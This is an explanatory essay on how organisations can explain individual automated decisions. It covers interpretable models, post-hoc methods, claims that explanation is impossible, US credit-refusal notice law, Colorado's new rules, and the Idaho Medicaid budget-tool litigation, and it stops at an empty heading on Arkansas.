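# Explaining individual automated decisions: what can be designed in, and which claims of impossibility to doubt

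## What it means to explain one decision, and what "impossible" can mean

Banks, welfare agencies, employers and online platforms use software to make or prepare decisions about individual people, such as who gets a loan, how many hours of home care someone receives, or whose account to block. An individual explanation gives the reasons for one such decision about one person, whereas a general description of the system is the same for everyone. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system to make decisions, has often bought the software from another company, the vendor, and knows less about how it works than the people affected would assume. European data-protection law gives those people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions, but scholars disagree about how much explanation comes with that right.

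When a bank refuses someone a loan and the applicant asks why, they may want to know how the bank's system works in general, meaning what information it uses and what counts most. They may want to know why their particular details led to a refusal. Or they may want to know whether the refusal was right. A true answer to one of these questions may not answer the others. For example, a bank can explain exactly how its system reached a refusal even if the refusal was wrong because it was based on a stranger's unpaid debt.

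*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation, which recounts what happened in the process, from a justification, which gives reasons for accepting the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) instead reserves "justification" for the defence of using a model at all, on everyone it will assess, and treats a mistake in one person's case as a separate matter. The second distinction is more useful to a refused loan applicant, because a lender can show a good record over many thousands of loans and still be wrong about this one.

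### From features to a refusal

A credit-scoring system takes in features, which are single pieces of information about an applicant, such as income, existing debt or the number of recent defaults (debts not repaid on time). A model uses these features to compute a score, here an estimate of how likely the applicant is to fail to repay. Developers train the model with a program that adjusts the model's numbers until the scores fit the records of whether past borrowers repaid. The bank then sets a threshold and refuses everyone who scores above it.

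In the simplest models the score is a weighted sum. Tajouri and colleagues give this one:

score = 0.5 × recent defaults − 0.2 × income − 0.3 × credit history

The formula doesn't specify units. Suppose income is measured in thousands of euros a month, and a good credit history counts as 1 and a poor one as 0. An applicant with two recent defaults, €900 a month and a poor history scores 1.0 − 0.18 − 0 = 0.82. A bank that refuses everyone above 0.6 would refuse this applicant.

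The 0.6 threshold is not part of the formula. Somebody at the bank chose it, and with a threshold of 0.85 the same applicant would have got the loan. So explaining the score only partly explains the refusal. If a loan officer sees the score and makes the final decision, the explanation also has to cover how the officer used it.

### Readable models, black boxes and explanations added afterwards

The three-feature sum is an inherently interpretable model, which means people can follow its calculation, so the calculation itself is the explanation. A small decision tree is another. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* (Douglas, 2025) gives a loan example in which the bank can trace each step from the applicant's income and employment history to the result. Some models of this kind are harder to follow than others, though. A weighted sum over three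 hundred features is just as simple in form, but it has too many terms for anyone to keep in mind.

A black-box model is one whose calculation people cannot follow. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the function may be either too complicated for any human to understand, as with a large neural network, or proprietary. A proprietary function could be quite simple, and its owner could publish it at any time.

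For a black box, a deployer can still offer a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has decided, usually by testing how the output changes with the input. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's details, runs them through the black box and fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs. SHAP divides the score among the features. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, it starts from the model's average output of 0.4, adds 0.3 for two recent defaults and 0.2 for a low income, and subtracts 0.1 for a stable job to reach the applicant's score of 0.8. Both are feature attribution methods, which give each feature a share of the result. A counterfactual explanation instead names a change that would have altered the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an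 applicant who earns £30,000, is refused a loan, and learns that it would have been granted at an income of £45,000.

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the system reached the decision. An unfaithful explanation can still predict the system's outputs well. Rudin, who argues for replacing black boxes with readable models in high-stakes decisions, imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history and has no access to race. Because both features correlate with race in American data, a second model could imitate the first quite accurately with the rule that a defendant will be arrested because they are black. A defendant who relied on that rule would contest the use of race, which played no part in the calculation, and would not learn that they should check their criminal record.

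### What the applicant wants the explanation for

In the worked example above, several counterfactuals are true. With one recent default instead of two, the score falls to 0.32 and the bank approves the loan. With a good credit history, it falls to 0.52. With an income of €2,000, it comes to exactly 0.6, which is not above the threshold. The bank should choose which of these to mention based on what the applicant plans to do next.

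Someone who accepts the refusal and wants a better decision next time needs recourse, meaning something they can change to get one. The income figure serves that purpose. Someone who thinks the bank made a mistake needs contestability, the ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. If one of the two defaults belongs to another person of the same name, the applicant needs to know the count of defaults and should get the loan now, at their current income. Huang and Grote add that recourse assumes cooperation and a sound decision, whereas a person who contests a decision faces an institution that may prefer to keep the error hidden. In their view, information is useful for contesting a decision if it shows a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review, even if it does not prove the case.

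Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people understand a decision, contest it and change the next one. Huang and Grote reply that no single counterfactual can be relied on both for contesting a decision and for changing the next one. In their example, a hiring model rejects a man called Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him the job is one more year of experience, but he would also have got it had he been white. The counterfactual about experience tells him what to improve, but the one about race gives him grounds for a complaint, and a program that searches for the smallest change will never report it. A deployer free to choose among true counterfactuals can choose one that gives no grounds for complaint. Their argument is strongest for traits such as race and age, which nobody can change on advice. When the problem is wrong data, a plain list of the inputs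 reveals it more directly than a counterfactual does.

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out six types of explanation in *What goes into an explanation?*, produced with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. An appeal may need three of them. A "data explanation" lists the information used in a person's case, so that they can dispute anything incorrect or irrelevant. A "rationale explanation" gives the reasons for the decision, so that they can challenge it or change their behaviour. A "responsibility explanation" identifies whom to contact for human review.

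Auditors and developers want a different kind of explanation. Tajouri and colleagues' version for developers includes each feature's contribution on a logarithmic scale, the model's overall accuracy statistics, and a warning that errors are frequent for applicants under 30 with low but stable incomes. It would baffle most applicants. Their most practical version for a lay reader is advice to raise monthly income by 100 euros. It contains nothing an auditor could check and no reason the applicant could dispute.

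Researchers disagree about how much a person needs to know to contest a decision. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what legal experts require of explanations under European law, treats understanding how the model works as a precondition, along with knowing the reason for the particular result. Wachter and colleagues deny that contesting a decision requires knowing the model's internal logic. The case of the namesake's default supports them, because the applicant can win that appeal without knowing any of the model's weights. But an applicant who objects that the model weighs defaults too heavily needs to know how it weighs them.

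People outside the profession also want explanations for different purposes in different settings. For the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019), 36 members of the public on two citizens' juries chose between three imaginary systems, which were 75% accurate with a full explanation, 85% accurate with a partial one, and 95% accurate with none. For stroke diagnosis and kidney matching, most chose accuracy. For job shortlisting and selecting offenders for rehabilitation, they leaned towards explanation, for reasons that included checking that a rejection was correct, getting feedback to improve on, and proving there was no bias. No juror wanted an explanation in every context. The ICO deliberately forced the choice between accuracy and explanation, and acknowledged that some experts think it a false one, so the result shows what people value but not whether the trade-off exists.

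### The grounds for saying no

Deployers and vendors who say they cannot explain a decision tend to rely on one of five grounds:

- The model is too complex for anyone to follow. Douglas puts large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this class.
- A readable model would be less accurate, so that people would pay for explanations with worse decisions. Douglas accepts this as a general tendency; Rudin calls the necessary trade-off a myth.
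- The method is a trade secret, and an explanation would hand it to competitors.
- Disclosure would help cheats, who could arrange their details to suit the model.
- Nobody kept the records. A provenance record is a stored trace of the data, model version, rules and people that contributed to a decision, and without one the deployer may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

Participants in the ICO's industry discussions also worried that an explanation might expose other people's personal data, for instance by comparing the applicant with similar borrowers.

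None of these grounds settles what "impossible" means. The philosopher Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* that the reasons for wanting such a right call for something "difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems". European data-protection regulators, then working jointly as the Article 29 Working Party (WP29), separated difficulty from impossibility in their 2018 guidelines on transparency. They wrote that "There are no degrees of impossibility", and that an organisation claiming it must demonstrate what actually prevents it from informing people. The guidelines deal with notices that an organisation has obtained someone's data, not with explanations of decisions, but the word needs the same care in both contexts because it has at least four senses.

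The strictest is that mathematics rules the explanation out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that a system which performs well in a complex setting cannot have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough for people to take in. Small terms aside, their inequality is:

expected log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ expected C(Y | X)

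Perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the right outputs, so the first term is small for a good system. C(Y | X), the conditional Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output Y from the input X. If even the shortest program is long, the explanation of a good system must also be long. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) contains a related theorem that any explanation simpler than the model must contain some error.

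Both results concern explanations of what a system would do with every input. The loan applicant asks about one input, and Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the application. Their theorem also places almost no limit on the explanation when the right output is just yes or no, as in a credit decision. A very short program can print either word, so the right-hand side of the inequality is close to zero.

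In a weaker sense, "impossible" means that this particular design cannot provide the explanation. A bank that has installed a neural network with millions of weights cannot hand over a readable calculation, whatever it spends, though it could have installed the three-feature sum. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that most claimed opacity results from such choices. Computers are deterministic, so engineers can make even a system that uses random numbers reproduce its past behaviour exactly, and Kroll calls it malpractice to omit this where it matters. The argument is persuasive when the deployer is commissioning the system, but it is less help to an applicant who asks two years later, when the data are irretrievably lost. Kroll also thinks a right to individual explanations gives little real understanding and neglects unfairness to whole groups, and would rather make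 organisations document and test their designs. The legal scholar Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, accepts that some systems are opaque by nature, so that even experts may fail to explain their decisions, and concludes that society might have to accept this or keep certain decisions away from machines.

"Impossible" can also mean too expensive or too much work. In March 2019 the ICO and the Turing Institute held a discussion with chief data officers and other senior executives. Some of them thought that organisations were using technical infeasibility as an excuse, and that the money and staff required were the more likely obstacle. This was one roundtable's opinion of other firms, from before large language models came into wide use, but the participants had little to gain from saying it. Expense and effort can be legitimate reasons, and WP29 accepted that a large hospital need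 not write to every next of kin whom patients name on its forms. But an organisation that claims disproportionate effort has to weigh that effort against the effect on the people left uninformed, and document the result.

Lastly, an explanation may exist that the organisation does not want to give. Organisations that cite trade secrecy or the fear of cheating are usually in this position, since both reasons depend on there being something to disclose. The ICO's *Benefits and risks* advises organisations to start from openness, and to justify and document whatever they withhold. It says that a useful explanation will not normally reveal source code or trade secrets, but that the case for withholding information is stronger where a system looks for fraud. Occasionally the law forbids disclosure. WP29 described a bank that receives a report of a suspicious transfer and would commit a crime by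 tipping off the account holder. The regulators thought that even this bank should tell all its customers, when they open an account, that it may process their data to detect money laundering.

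## Credit refusals in the United States: reasons required by law since the 1970s

American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since 1977, long before anyone used machine learning to decide on loans. Credit therefore shows how an ongoing duty to explain decisions affects the systems organisations build.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, religion, age and other grounds, and gave refused applicants a right to reasons. The Senate committee behind the amendments wanted this right to make it harder for lenders to discriminate and to show applicants where their credit was deficient. Congress thus wanted one short notice to serve both contestability and recourse.

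The Federal Reserve Board wrote the details into a rule called Regulation B. A 2010 law transferred this job to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which republished the rule in 2011. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* applies to all credit, including loans to businesses. Under section 1002.9(b)(2), the reasons a lender gives "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". An adverse action is a refusal or a similar decision, such as cutting the limit on someone's card. Under the same section, a lender cannot meet this requirement by stating only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

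A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender to tell the applicant if it relied on a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments. In 2011 the Federal Reserve Board added the applicant's credit score to the model notices that lenders can copy, because Congress had started to require lenders to disclose it. Lenders often combine this notice and the reasons for refusal in one letter, but a lender that names the credit bureau must still give its reasons.

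### How a scorecard works

Lenders could meet the duty fairly easily because many already used scorecards. A scorecard is a table of points. Its developers choose some features, which the credit industry calls factors, and divide each into bands. Someone who has borrowed 80% of their card limits might get 20 points for credit use, while someone who has borrowed 10% might get 60. The lender adds up the points and refuses anyone below a pass mark. A high score means low risk, the reverse of the earlier loan formula.

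The points usually come from logistic regression, a method that estimates the odds that a borrower will repay. Developers then rescale the estimate into convenient numbers:

score = offset + (D / ln 2) × ln(odds of repaying)

D is the number of points that doubles the odds, and the offset shifts the whole scale up or down. Suppose D is 20 and the pass mark corresponds to odds of 20 to 1, meaning that twenty borrowers repay for each one who defaults. An applicant 40 points below the pass mark then has odds of 5 to 1, because the odds halve twice. In an ordinary scorecard, each factor's points depend only on that factor, so anyone with the table can see where an applicant lost points.

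That makes a scorecard an inherently interpretable model, but the lender still has to choose which factors to name in the letter. Almost every applicant, including those who pass, gets fewer than the maximum points on several factors, and listing them all would obscure the main ones. Lenders therefore use reason codes, which are short standard statements such as "length of employment", and select a few of them by applying a fixed rule to the applicant's score.

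### Two lawful ways to pick the reasons

The official commentary on Regulation B, the CFPB's *Supplement I to Part 1002* (2014), describes two acceptable ways to choose which reasons to give. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below it. The lender can take the average over people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, or over all applicants. The commentary also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. It does not require a specific number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

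In this example, an applicant scores 120 points in total and the pass mark is 160. The table shows how far the applicant falls short on each factor under each comparison.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 15 | 60 | 20 |
| Credit use | 20 | 45 | 25 | 30 | 10 |
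| Length of history | 35 | 40 | 5 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent applications | 25 | 25 | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 120 | 165 | 45 | 170 | 50 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant's two main problems are credit use and then payment history, but compared with all applicants they are payment history and then length of history. If the lender gives only two reasons and switches from the first group's average to the second's, it leaves credit use out of the letter, even though the applicant's details, the points and the refusal are the same.

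The difference matters to the applicant, who could pay down their cards within a few months, whereas a missed payment can stay on an American credit report for seven years and a longer history takes time to build. The comparison with people who just passed is the better guide to getting approved, because it shows what successful applicants near the pass mark have. The comparison with all applicants shows how this person differs from the lender's usual customers. Both are faithful to the scorecard, but the question "Why was I refused?" doesn't specify whom to compare the applicant with, and neither does the table of points.

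The way developers group factors also affects which reason comes first. If they split payment history into late payments and debts sent to collectors, and the 20-point shortfall against all applicants divides equally between them, each falls short by 10 points. Length of history, at 15, then becomes the first reason in the letter, even though the applicant's record and total score are the same.

A lender should make these choices when it commissions the scorecard, write them down and apply them to every applicant, so that staff cannot pick a convenient reason case by case. It should also specify when the averages are calculated, because the commentary lets lenders do this either while developing the system or while using it. If the mix of applicants changes, old averages can produce a different first reason from current ones.

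### Models built to produce reasons

The duty also shaped the more complicated models that came after scorecards. An applicant whose notice names "length of credit history" will normally assume that their history is too short. If the notice came from a scorecard with sensible bands, they are right. But a neural network may learn odd patterns from its training data, such as giving a lower score to someone with six years of history than to an otherwise identical person with four. A reason code from that model could name the right factor and still mislead the applicant about whether their history was too short or too long.

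Developers can prevent this with a monotonic constraint, which guarantees that a better value on a factor never worsens the score. If the model's score is f and a higher value of the factor x is better, the condition is:

f(x + d, everything else unchanged) ≥ f(x, everything else unchanged), for every positive d

Developers can guarantee that improving a factor never lowers the score from a neural network by coding every factor so that higher means better, allowing no negative weights, and using only functions that never fall as their input rises. When a factor improves, each intermediate sum then rises or stays the same, and so does the final score. Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, patented a constrained neural network for credit scoring and sells it as NeuroDecision. Developers of models made of many decision trees can get the same guarantee by rejecting any split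 that would reverse the required direction.

The constraint makes a model less accurate when the real pattern isn't one-directional. Someone with no credit cards and someone with fifteen may both be riskier than someone with three, and a model that must treat more cards as always better, or always worse, will misjudge the risk of one of them. The developers can leave that factor unconstrained, but then the applicant can't tell from its reason code whether to have more cards or fewer. FICO's 2018 competition provided some evidence of how much accuracy lenders give up for readable models.

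A monotonic constraint also doesn't make a network readable, so the lender still needs a way to find each factor's share of a refusal. It could replace the applicant's value on one factor at a time with a reference value and see how much the score rises. But suppose a model that satisfies the constraint awards 30 extra points only when payment history and credit use are both good. An applicant who is weak on both gains none of those points by improving only one, so this test would attribute the missing 30 points to neither factor. A scorecard avoids this problem because the points for one factor never depend on another. Some lenders instead use SHAP to divide up the score, which has the difficulties of post-hoc explanation.

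### Whether complexity is an excuse under federal law

In June 2022 the bureau took the position, in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), that lenders may not use a model too complicated for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the circular as covering creditors that use complex algorithms, including machine learning, in any aspect of their credit decisions. A lender could not use its failure to understand its own method as a defence. The bureau accepted that lenders might use post-hoc explanations, but warned that these approximate the model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy.

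The CFPB withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The bureau's own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, confirms this and also includes Circular 2023-03, which had warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when it did not accurately describe the real one. Krieg DeVault reports that the bureau's general grounds were that no one should rely on guidance that went beyond the law, and that even lawful guidance should return only if it was needed to reduce the compliance burden. Neither ground is a finding that complexity excuses a lender from giving reasons.

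The duty comes from the statute and Regulation B, which the withdrawal could not repeal. The official commentary is more exact than the circular was in requiring that the reasons relate to and accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that cannot work out which factors those were cannot comply. Lenders have lost an official statement of how the bureau interprets the rule in this situation, and applicants have lost a sign that it would enforce that interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center, which supports lawyers acting for consumers, counts 67 withdrawn documents and explains how those lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC, 2025). That matters because refused applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act without waiting for the bureau.

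Regulation B changed in 2026, but the requirement to give reasons survived. According to the law firm Cooley, in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a rule in force since 21 July made three changes:

- It removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group.
- It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying.
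- It restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), on congress.wiki, reproduces the bureau's summary, which lists the same three subjects. The consultancy KPMG (2026) describes a second rule, which narrows the collection of data on small-business lending. Neither rule changes the duty to give specific, principal reasons.

The end of the effects test reduces what an applicant can do with a reason. Suppose a letter names length of residence, and that factor excludes recent immigrants far more often than other people. Before July 2026 the applicant could have used this to start a claim under Regulation B, even without evidence that the lender meant to exclude anyone. The bureau now says the Act does not allow such claims. The letter can still help someone who suspects deliberate discrimination or whose address records are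 wrong.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado's law covers more kinds of decisions than the federal rules, though not all of its requirements go further. An AI law passed in 2024 would have required deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the new act on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Those duties apply when an automated system materially influences a decision about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services.

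The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives a deployer 30 days after an adverse decision to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and what types and sources of personal data it used. The person can correct factual errors and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable", but cannot demand that a score or prediction be corrected. The disclosure duty does not include the words "principal reasons", so a deployer could describe a system's role accurately ("it produced a score, which our staff reviewed") without telling the person what had counted against them.

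The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), drafted in August, would restore a duty to give specific principal reasons. A deployer that could not explain those reasons accurately would break the law. This would revive the federal bureau's withdrawn position on complexity as a binding state rule that covers many decisions besides credit. Deployers would also have to identify any inferences they relied on. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord demands a double deposit because a system gave the tenant a risk score of 82 out of 100 for future property damage. The landlord would have to disclose that score, along with the rental history and credit score behind it. Deployers could withhold trade secrets but would have to tell the person that they had done so.

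For an ordinary loan refusal, the draft would require a lender that sends the federal notice to add only instructions for getting more information and an explanation of rights under Colorado law. The reasons would still be those Regulation B requires. The full Colorado disclosure would apply to decisions that federal credit notices don't cover, such as a bank's choice to send a card debt to collectors because it infers from the customer's location and payment record that they are unlikely to pay. The American Financial Services Association (AFSA), which represents consumer lenders, objects that even the short addition would require lenders to draft a new disclosure and build it into their loan systems. AFSA (2026) warned in September that companies might have two months or less to do this once the rules were settled.

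Those rules were still a draft on 26 October, when the US Chamber of Commerce objected to the revised version of 6 October. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that people should receive the categories of data behind a score but not the score itself, because a disclosed score could help someone reverse-engineer the model. One applicant's 120 points would reveal little about a scorecard, but a competitor could learn a lot by pooling hundreds of scores with the matching data. The federal notices have included credit scores since 2011, which weakens the general objection, but those scores usually come from a widely sold product rather than a lender's private model. Crenshaw also wants the state to exempt tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as simple cut-offs, although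 these include some of the easiest systems to explain.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January, and only that office can enforce the act. Until 2030, if the office thinks a violation can be fixed, it must usually give the company 60 days to do so before enforcing the act. Someone who gets no proper disclosure under the Colorado act has no new right to sue, unlike a person refused credit under the federal Act.

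California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), Californians will be able to ask how a system processed their information to produce its output, but only when the system makes a significant decision without real human involvement. Much lending will fall outside the rules because California's privacy act exempts personal data already covered by federal financial-privacy law.

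### What the notices leave out

Critics complain that the federal notices are formulaic and hard to act on, and the official commentary supports that complaint. It says a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The model form also provides a list of stock phrases for the lender to tick. A letter can comply without stating the pass mark, how far short the applicant fell, or what change would have been enough.

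For the applicant with 120 points, a letter based on people who just passed would list credit use first. If the applicant pays down their cards until they match that group's average, they gain 25 points and reach 145, and the lender refuses them again. They also need the 15 points for payment history to reach 160. A principal reason is the largest contribution to a shortfall under some comparison. Fixing it may not change the decision, though an applicant could easily read the letter as a promise that it will.

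The notices are more useful when the data are wrong. An applicant who has never missed a payment but reads "delinquent obligations" knows which part of their credit record to check. The Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles them to a free copy of the credit report behind the refusal if they ask within 60 days. If the lender counted a stranger's debt against them, the report should show it.

Little direct evidence shows how many recipients understand their letters well enough to do either. Regulation B does not require lenders to test notices on applicants or to track what people do afterwards. Under Colorado's August draft, notices must use plain language, but "credit score and length of employment" is a specific enough statement of reasons. An applicant told that their credit score was too low still has to find out what lowered it.

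## Home-care cuts in Idaho and Arkansas: simple formulas that officials could not explain

A lender that uses a scorecard can explain a refusal because its staff have the table of points and know which version they used. In 2011 Idaho's health department set care budgets for disabled adults with a formula much like a scorecard, but when budgets fell, nobody there could tell people why. Arkansas had a similar problem in 2016 with a formula for hours of home care. Both disputes concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, which the states run partly with federal money.

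### Idaho's budget tool

The Idaho programme pays for support at home for adults with developmental disabilities who could otherwise live in an institution. It had 3,288 participants in July 2013. Once a year an assessor visits each participant, talks to a relative or guardian, and fills in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, dressing and toileting. The assessor copies the answers into a spreadsheet, which calculates the most that the person's carers can normally bill for the coming year.

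The formula was a sum:

budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + ...

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) gives part of the budget calculation for one plaintiff, K.C. The spreadsheet started from a constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation. The result was $30,167.94, which other answers then raised or lowered to reach the final budget.

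Anyone with the spreadsheet could follow how it added up the amounts, so the tool was an inherently interpretable model. The source of the amounts was less obvious. A department employee had derived them by using statistical software to predict people's future spending from their assessments and past spending. Someone could therefore check that the spreadsheet had correctly added $8,881.87 for a living situation without knowing why it added that much.

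In July 2011 the department changed the formula to account for where people lived. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the constant fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, the amounts for other answers changed, and needing help with mobility no longer counted. Many budgets dropped that autumn. In its letters, the department told people it had used their needs form and case file, then gave the new figure without a reason for the change.

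### One person's reduction

A plaintiff known as K.S. had a budget of $42,887.07 one year and $34,218.66 the next, a cut of $8,668.41, or about 20%. (K.S. and K.C. may be the same person, since the judge cites one exhibit for both. If so, her remaining answers added a net $4,050.72 to the partial sum above.)

After K.S. and others sued, the department proposed a fuller notice with the completed needs form and the spreadsheet attached, which people could compare with the previous year's. Judge B. Lynn Winmill tried this comparison with K.S.'s papers and could not find the reason for the cut. Nothing had obviously changed in her condition or needs. The layout of the form had changed, and the payments for nursing, psychotropic medication and transport may have changed too, but the judge couldn't tell from the documents.

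The difficulty is that a cut from one year to the next involves two versions of the formula. The change can be split like this:

change in budget = (new answers, old formula − old answers, old formula) + (new answers, new formula − new answers, old formula)

The first bracket is the effect of changes in the person, and the second is the effect of changes in the formula. If K.S.'s answers were the same in both years, the first bracket is zero and the whole cut came from the new formula. The lower constant alone reduced her budget by $30,488.90. If both budgets came straight from the formula, the other changes added back $21,820.49. In a true and useful notice, the department could have told her that her needs had not changed, that it had lowered everyone's starting amount, and which of the new payments had not made up the difference.

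No one had all the information needed to write that notice. The assessor knew K.S.'s answers, but assessors did not set the dollar amounts or need to know them. Department officials knew that the formula had changed but had not assessed K.S. The program that printed the notices used a single database record, which did not include the previous year's figures.

The department objected that explanations would require two more analysts, at a combined $131,600 a year, and possibly a new database system costing millions. A former assessor, Laurel Larsen, testified that listing the changed answers and the reasons for them would take 30 minutes or less. Her estimate covered only changes in the person, and the judge also wanted officials to add a short statement of any changes in the system that affected the participant. The judge thought the department had overstated the cost. In 2016 the same judge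 ordered it to pay $400,234 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees, which would have covered the two analysts for about three years.

The proposed notice also described a rule for large changes. The spreadsheet produced a middle, a low and a high figure for each person. If the middle figure differed from last year's budget by more than 25%, the department used the high or low one instead. In the department's own example, the three figures were $40,800, $24,000 and $57,600:

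| Last year's budget | Middle figure compared with last year | This year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| $62,000 | 34% lower | $57,600 |
| $52,000 | 22% lower | $40,800 |
| $32,000 | 28% higher | $24,000 |

The rule was presumably meant to soften sudden changes. But the formula had produced a much higher figure than last year's for the person in the last row, and under the rule that person would get $8,000 less than last year. Two people with identical needs could also receive amounts $33,600 apart because they had received different amounts the year before. The cover sheet on the notice stated the rule but gave the worked example only in a footnote, so a participant could easily miss a good reason to appeal.

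### What the trade-secret claim was protecting

In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (Eppink, 2023), the plaintiffs' lawyer told a US Senate committee how the case began. Eppink had asked the department in writing how it turned assessments into budgets, and its attorneys replied that the system was a trade secret. Within weeks of the lawsuit, the department disclosed the system under a court order. It was a fairly basic Excel spreadsheet with the formulas in hidden cells. The department had written the formulas itself, so it was not protecting a vendor's product.

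Even with the formulas, Eppink's team could not tell why some budgets had fallen so sharply. They questioned the employee who devised the formulas, the head of the disabilities bureau, the assessment supervisor and others. Each witness named someone else who might know, until the referrals led back to people already questioned. There was little documentation. The plaintiffs spent more than $40,000 on a statistician, a Medicaid budget specialist and an expert on developmental disability to work out how the department had built the tool and what was wrong with it. This account comes from Eppink, who was opposing the department in a lawsuit, but the judge's findings support its main points.

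The department had started with 3,512 participants' records from 2009 and 2010 and threw out about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. Of the rest, 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use only 733, and did not find out at the time why the software had rejected the others. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) puts the unused share at 66%, apparently counting only the records left after the first discard. Of all 3,512 records, 79% went unused.

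The department answered that 733 records were enough for statistical significance. But a large sample does not help if the missing people differ from those who remain, and the department's own analyst had found that one region, around the city of Caldwell, was substantially underrepresented. The department also knew it should recalculate the tool every year but had not. Its staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but the department had never checked the actual number. It later said that lawyers had advised it to stop testing during the lawsuit.

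Until the department abolished this form of review, staff reconsidered disputed budgets and increased 62% of them. This suggests that many of those who complained were right, but it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with adequate budgets had little reason to ask for a review.

Even the best individual explanation of K.S.'s cut would not have revealed these faults. She could have learned exactly which amounts had changed without learning that the department had calculated them from a fifth of its records. To contest the formula itself, the plaintiffs needed the data and the history of how the department had built it.

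### What due process required

The Due Process Clause of the US Constitution bars a state from taking someone's property without fair procedures. The Ninth Circuit held that participants had a property interest in their benefits and that the state was probably depriving them of it by lowering their budgets. The state therefore had to give its reasons "in sufficient detail that the affected party can prepare a responsive defense". This is more demanding than the standard for US credit notices, where a lender can name a factor without saying how it counted against the applicant. But it applies to government bodies, not to a private bank or employer.

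Courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is and how far extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. In its 2016 ruling, the court applied this test to a 20-page assessment booklet called the SIB-R. Assessors scored dozens of abilities in it, added up the points by hand and copied the totals onto worksheets. An error of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales and thought people would learn which answers to give.

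The judge noted that participants could not prove an error in a document that the department could keep out of the hearing. The publisher's concerns were real, but they could be managed by using only the relevant scoring pages in hearings, under a confidentiality order. European data-protection law has its own rules for weighing trade secrets, but the judge's solution did not depend on American law in any obvious way.

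The judge also held that the budget tool was unconstitutional because it was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits. The department had to prepare plans to improve the tool and test it regularly, to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to define the "health and safety" need that would justify a higher budget, and to find each participant a suitable person to help them appeal. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. A service coordinator testified that most of her clients could not read the notice. An explanation could help those clients only if someone else could read it and act on it for them.

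A third draft notice failed because of a box that the assessor could tick if they had "observed or verified" a change in the participant. The judge accepted that a notice would be adequate if it included the assessor's observation that the person spoke and dressed themselves better than before. But an assessor who had relied on someone else's word could tick the same box without naming the source, so the participant would have nothing to dispute.

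### Arkansas's care groups

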